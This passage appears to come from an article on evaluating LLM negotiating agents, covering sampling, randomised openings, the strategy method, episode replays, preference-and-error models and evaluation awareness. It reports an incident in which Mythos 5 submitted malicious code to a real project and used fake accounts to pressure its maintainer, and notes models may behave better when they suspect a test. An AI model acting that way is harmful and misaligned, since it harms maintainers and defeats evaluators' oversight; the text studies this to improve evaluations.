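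The first version of the study, released in March 2026, credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing". In an auction, the software replaced unusable answers with the theoretically optimal bid, so a model that failed to answer appeared to bid perfectly. An evaluator therefore needs to keep the raw answers and mark every move the software supplied.

An evaluator who can't read every transcript can read all the breakdowns and a matched sample of settlements, as in a case-control study, but she must record the sampling rates. Suppose 200 episodes with a narrow bargaining range produce 80 breakdowns, and 800 with a wide range produce 20. If she matches each breakdown with one settlement from the same group, half the transcripts she reads in each group will be breakdowns, and the width of the range will seem not to matter. She can recover the true breakdown rates of 40% and 2.5% if she knows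 that she sampled 80 of the 120 narrow-range settlements and 20 of the 780 wide-range ones.

### Assigning opponents and openings

Even a perfect log reflects the agents' choices of whom to challenge. Suppose two agents behave identically once a dispute begins, and each breaks down in 5% of disputes with soft opponents and 30% of disputes with firm ones. If the first picks soft opponents nine times in ten and the second picks firm opponents nine times in ten, their overall breakdown rates will be 7.5% and 27.5%. If the evaluator instead assigned soft and firm opponents at random in equal numbers, both rates would be 17.5%. The second agent's preference for firm opponents may matter too, but the evaluator should measure it separately, in episodes where agents can choose or decline a dispute.

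An evaluation can randomise openings in the same way. If the software writes the first message and makes it a threat in a random half of the episodes, threats can't be more common where the bargaining range is narrow, except by chance. The difference in breakdown rates between the two halves then estimates the average effect of that threat. An agent's own threats might have a different effect, because the agent would choose when to make them and how to word them.

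### Asking about offers that never came

If an agent refuses 35 points and the talks end, the transcript doesn't show whether the agent would have taken 45. Experimenters can fill such gaps with the strategy method, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967. Each player says in advance what it would do in every situation the game might reach.

*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such answers match actual play. In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing to stop or pass. A player who stops takes the larger of two payoffs, while passing raises the larger payoff but lets the other player take it. Each of 192 people played six games, with up to six turns each, in three ways. They played turn by turn, chose in advance whether to stop or pass at each of their turns, or named the one turn at which they would stop.

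Actual play revealed a player's whole plan only 63% of the time, because a game that ends on the first move shows nothing about the second player's plan. Games lasted longer when participants named a single stopping point, ending at stage 4.00 on average compared with 3.86 in actual play. When participants chose separately for each turn, the average was also 3.86, and the results differed significantly from actual play in only one of the six games. Actual play always came last, so practice could have influenced the comparison, but the separate choices came earlier and gave almost the same average, which suggests that practice mattered little.

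Hu and colleagues attribute the effect to how the list of options changes what a careless player does. Someone choosing at random stops on the first turn half the time if the options are "stop" and "pass", but only a quarter of the time if the options are to stop on the first, second or third turn or never. Players who expect careless opponents then wait longer too. The theory predicted the direction of the effect but not which games would show it most strongly.

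For a negotiating agent, this suggests asking whether it would accept 30 points, then 40, then 50, instead of asking for the lowest amount it would accept. But the evidence comes from people, and the method doesn't always distort their choices. An earlier survey that Hu and colleagues cite found no difference from actual play in 16 of 29 comparisons, a difference in four and mixed results in nine. An evaluator should therefore check some of an agent's answers against what it does when it receives such an offer.

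### Replaying an episode with one fact changed

An evaluator can test a suspected cause by restarting an agent from a saved point. Suppose B made a low final offer without knowing what a breakdown was worth to A, and A refused. The evaluator could restart the episode from just before the offer, running it 100 times unchanged and 100 times after telling B what a breakdown was truly worth to A. If 80 of the unchanged runs broke down but only 20 of the others did, B's ignorance would account for most of the risk of breakdown at that point.

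The result applies only to that point in that episode. By round five, both agents have written messages on the assumption that B doesn't know A's payoff, and B may behave oddly if it suddenly learns the payoff. To learn what would have happened if B had always known, the evaluator has to rerun the episode from the start.

UK AISI used a related method after the July 2026 tests. In the worst case from those tests, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model in simulated versions of the original test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation, so the attack might have been an honest mistake. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when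 asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Mistaking real people for simulated ones therefore does not seem to explain all the attacks, unless the model judged the situation differently when asked than when acting. Evaluators face the same difficulty when an agent refuses a good offer, since it could have misjudged the offer or wanted the breakdown.

### Estimating preferences and errors together

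A statistical model can try to separate mistakes from preferences using many choices at once. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, assumed that an agent assigns each option a value U, which depends on its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and effects on the environment. In simplified form, the probability that it chooses option a is

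P(a) = (1 − ε) × exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(a′)) + ε/n

The sum runs over all n options. The term β measures how closely the agent's choices follow the values, and ε is the share of choices made at random. The full model also allows for short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last move. The researchers estimated the weights in U together with β and ε, so a low contribution to a shared fund could be attributed to selfishness, poor planning or both.

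They tested Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 in three games about contributing to a public good, preventing a shared loss and managing a common resource. Each model's partner followed a fixed rule that the model knew. They drew 500 scenarios at random for each game and had the models play 100 of them ten times each to show how much their choices varied.

The models also answered 15 sets of one-shot questions, such as how to divide money with someone else. In those answers they gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own, but in the games they gave it almost none. The gap remained in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation. A questionnaire about fairness would have been a poor guide to how these models played. Estimates from one game were more useful. They usually predicted choices in another game at least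 as accurately as assuming the model perfectly followed its instructions about what to value.

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that the split between preferences and errors isn't unique. The agents in their study knew their partner's rule, but a negotiating agent has to guess it, and a wrong guess could look like a preference. The model is also limited in how it can represent aggression, because the weight on the partner's payoff can't be negative. An agent that wanted to hurt its partner would have to appear in the estimates as one that likes inequality or makes many errors.

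Pechon-Elkins and Chun's audit shows how easily researchers can misread the error term. Their rationality parameter, λ, plays the same role as β. Suppose an agent picks the better of two options 73% of the time when their payoffs differ by 2 points, which gives a λ of 0.5. If every payoff is multiplied by ten and the agent behaves the same way, λ falls to 0.05, and the agent looks ten times less rational only because the units changed. Abels and colleagues avoid this by putting payoffs on a common scale and making the sizes of the main weights add up to 1.

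The standard for good play also depends on which game the evaluation assumes. In one of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's games, each player privately received a number from 1 to 6, claimed that number or a higher one, and decided which claims to challenge. The first version of the study analysed this game with payoffs the software never used, and gave 34% as the ideal rate of bluffing on low numbers. An exact solution of the real game gives 67%. A model that bluffed on a third of its low numbers would therefore have looked nearly perfect in the first analysis, even though it bluffed only about half as often as the ideal.

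In the corrected study, Pechon-Elkins and Chun still calculate λ from the old payoffs but no longer treat it as a measure of rationality. GPT-4o-mini had the highest λ although it bluffed least. A single bluffing rate fitted to each language model predicted new choices at least as well as any of the game-theoretic alternatives, so an evaluator should try this simple benchmark before interpreting a more complex model.

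Wording can change the estimates too. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same game in more formal language, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8% to 67%, while Claude Haiku's stayed at 59%. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so their estimates may depend on the wording.

A model that accurately predicts an agent's choices may not show how the agent makes them. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, compared Qwen2.5 before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The two versions chose almost identically in 144 simple games, but when the researchers controlled for the payoff incentive, an internal signal of that incentive helped predict the choice only in the trained version.

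### A design for two agents

Suppose a developer wants to know why agent A often fails to reach a deal. A and B have five rounds to divide 100 points, and B makes the last offer. If they don't agree, B gets 20 points and A gets either 20 or 60, drawn at random. A payoff of 60 makes A more resolved, because A loses less by refusing a deal. Some deal is always better for both, since together they get at most 80 points from a breakdown.

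In a random half of the episodes, B learns A's exact breakdown payoff. In the rest, B knows only that the payoff is equally likely to be 20 or 60. A always knows what B has been told. The software also randomly chooses which of several models plays B and whether A's first message contains a threat. No agent remembers earlier episodes. In a separate set of episodes, A may decline the dispute and keep 40 points, which shows how many breakdowns remain when agents can stay out.

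The log contains each random draw, both agents' instructions, every offer and raw answer, any move the software supplied, and the outcome. The developer first compares breakdown rates across the four combinations of payoff and information. The invented figures below show what she might find if there were a single cause.

| A's breakdown payoff | What B knows | Private information | Resolve | Aggression |
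|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Exact payoff | 2% | 2% | 25% |
| 20 | 20 or 60 | 2% | 2% | 25% |
| 60 | Exact payoff | 2% | 25% | 25% |
| 60 | 20 or 60 | 40% | 25% | 25% |

Private information should matter most when A's payoff is 60. If B doesn't know A's payoff, it can offer 61 and keep 39 for certain, or it can offer 21, which leaves B with 79 if A accepts and 20 if A refuses, an average of 49.5. If B cares only about points, it will offer 21, and an A whose payoff is 60 will refuse. The private information explanation fails if telling B the exact payoff doesn't reduce breakdowns when A's payoff is 60. Agents might still be unsure how hard the other will bargain, but this comparison doesn't test that.

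To test resolve, the developer compares payoffs of 20 and 60 in the episodes where B knows the exact figure. If the breakdown rate is the same for both, as bargaining theory predicts, resolve alone isn't the cause. If the rate rises, she should check which side refused which offer, because B may be refusing anything less than half.

Aggression should produce breakdowns even when A's payoff is 20 and B knows it, but frequent mistakes or a stubborn B would too. To separate these causes, the developer runs another 400 episodes in which the software makes A a single final offer. Half of the offers are 10 points above A's breakdown payoff and half are 10 points below.

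If A refuses almost no good offers, aggression can't explain the breakdowns. If A does refuse them, its responses to bad offers help distinguish aggression from error, as in the earlier example of 1,000 final offers. An error-prone agent would accept about as many bad offers as it refuses good ones. The size of the offer also matters. When A's breakdown payoff is 20, a good offer gives A 30 points and B 70, so A might refuse because the split is unequal. When the payoff is 60, a good offer gives A 70 and B 30, so A can't be protesting against getting the smaller share. Refusing both kinds of offer would be stronger evidence of a taste for conflict.

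Testing A with a single offer leaves out the argument that comes before a real breakdown, and A may turn hostile only after B has misled it. To check for this, the developer can restart a sample of failed and settled negotiations just before A's last answer, with B's offer changed to 10 points more than A's breakdown payoff. If several causes operate at once, the comparisons show how much each contributes. She can make these comparisons without estimating A's preferences or assuming that the agents are playing an equilibrium.

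### Rare breakdowns and suspicious agents

The design needs many more episodes when breakdowns are rare. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, distinguishing a breakdown rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 episodes per condition. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. Liang and Xu's agents failed to agree in only 1.1% of their main negotiations. A condition with no breakdowns in 300 episodes could still have a true rate of 1%.

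Comparing particular pairs of agents requires many games for the same reason. By Pechon-Elkins and Chun's conservative calculation, it takes 356 games to tell whether one model beats another 57% of the time instead of half the time. They had only 10 to 18 games of each type for each pair, so they drew no conclusions about individual pairs. Repeating one scenario many times only partly substitutes for using more scenarios, because it shows how the agents behave in that scenario but little about how they behave in others.

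Agents may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in the replayed incident because of improved training or because they realised they were being evaluated. More realistic scenarios can help. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe simulated runs that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use, but they still list evaluation awareness as a limitation.

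Random assignment protects the comparison between conditions only if suspicion of being tested affects them equally. In the two-agent design, telling B exactly what a breakdown is worth to A might make the negotiation look artificial. Breakdowns could then drop because B behaves better when it suspects a test, not because of the information itself. The developer could check for this by showing transcripts from each condition to fresh copies of the model and asking whether they come from a test.

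An evaluator shouldn't simply discard the episodes in which an agent mentions a test. Suspicion of being tested arises after random assignment and may depend on the assigned condition, so discarding those episodes would create a new selection effect. Suppose each of two conditions has 200 episodes and 40 breakdowns, and agents mention a test in 20 of the breakdowns in one condition but in no other episode. Discarding those 20 would lower that condition's breakdown rate from 20% to 11%, although both conditions had the same number of breakdowns.
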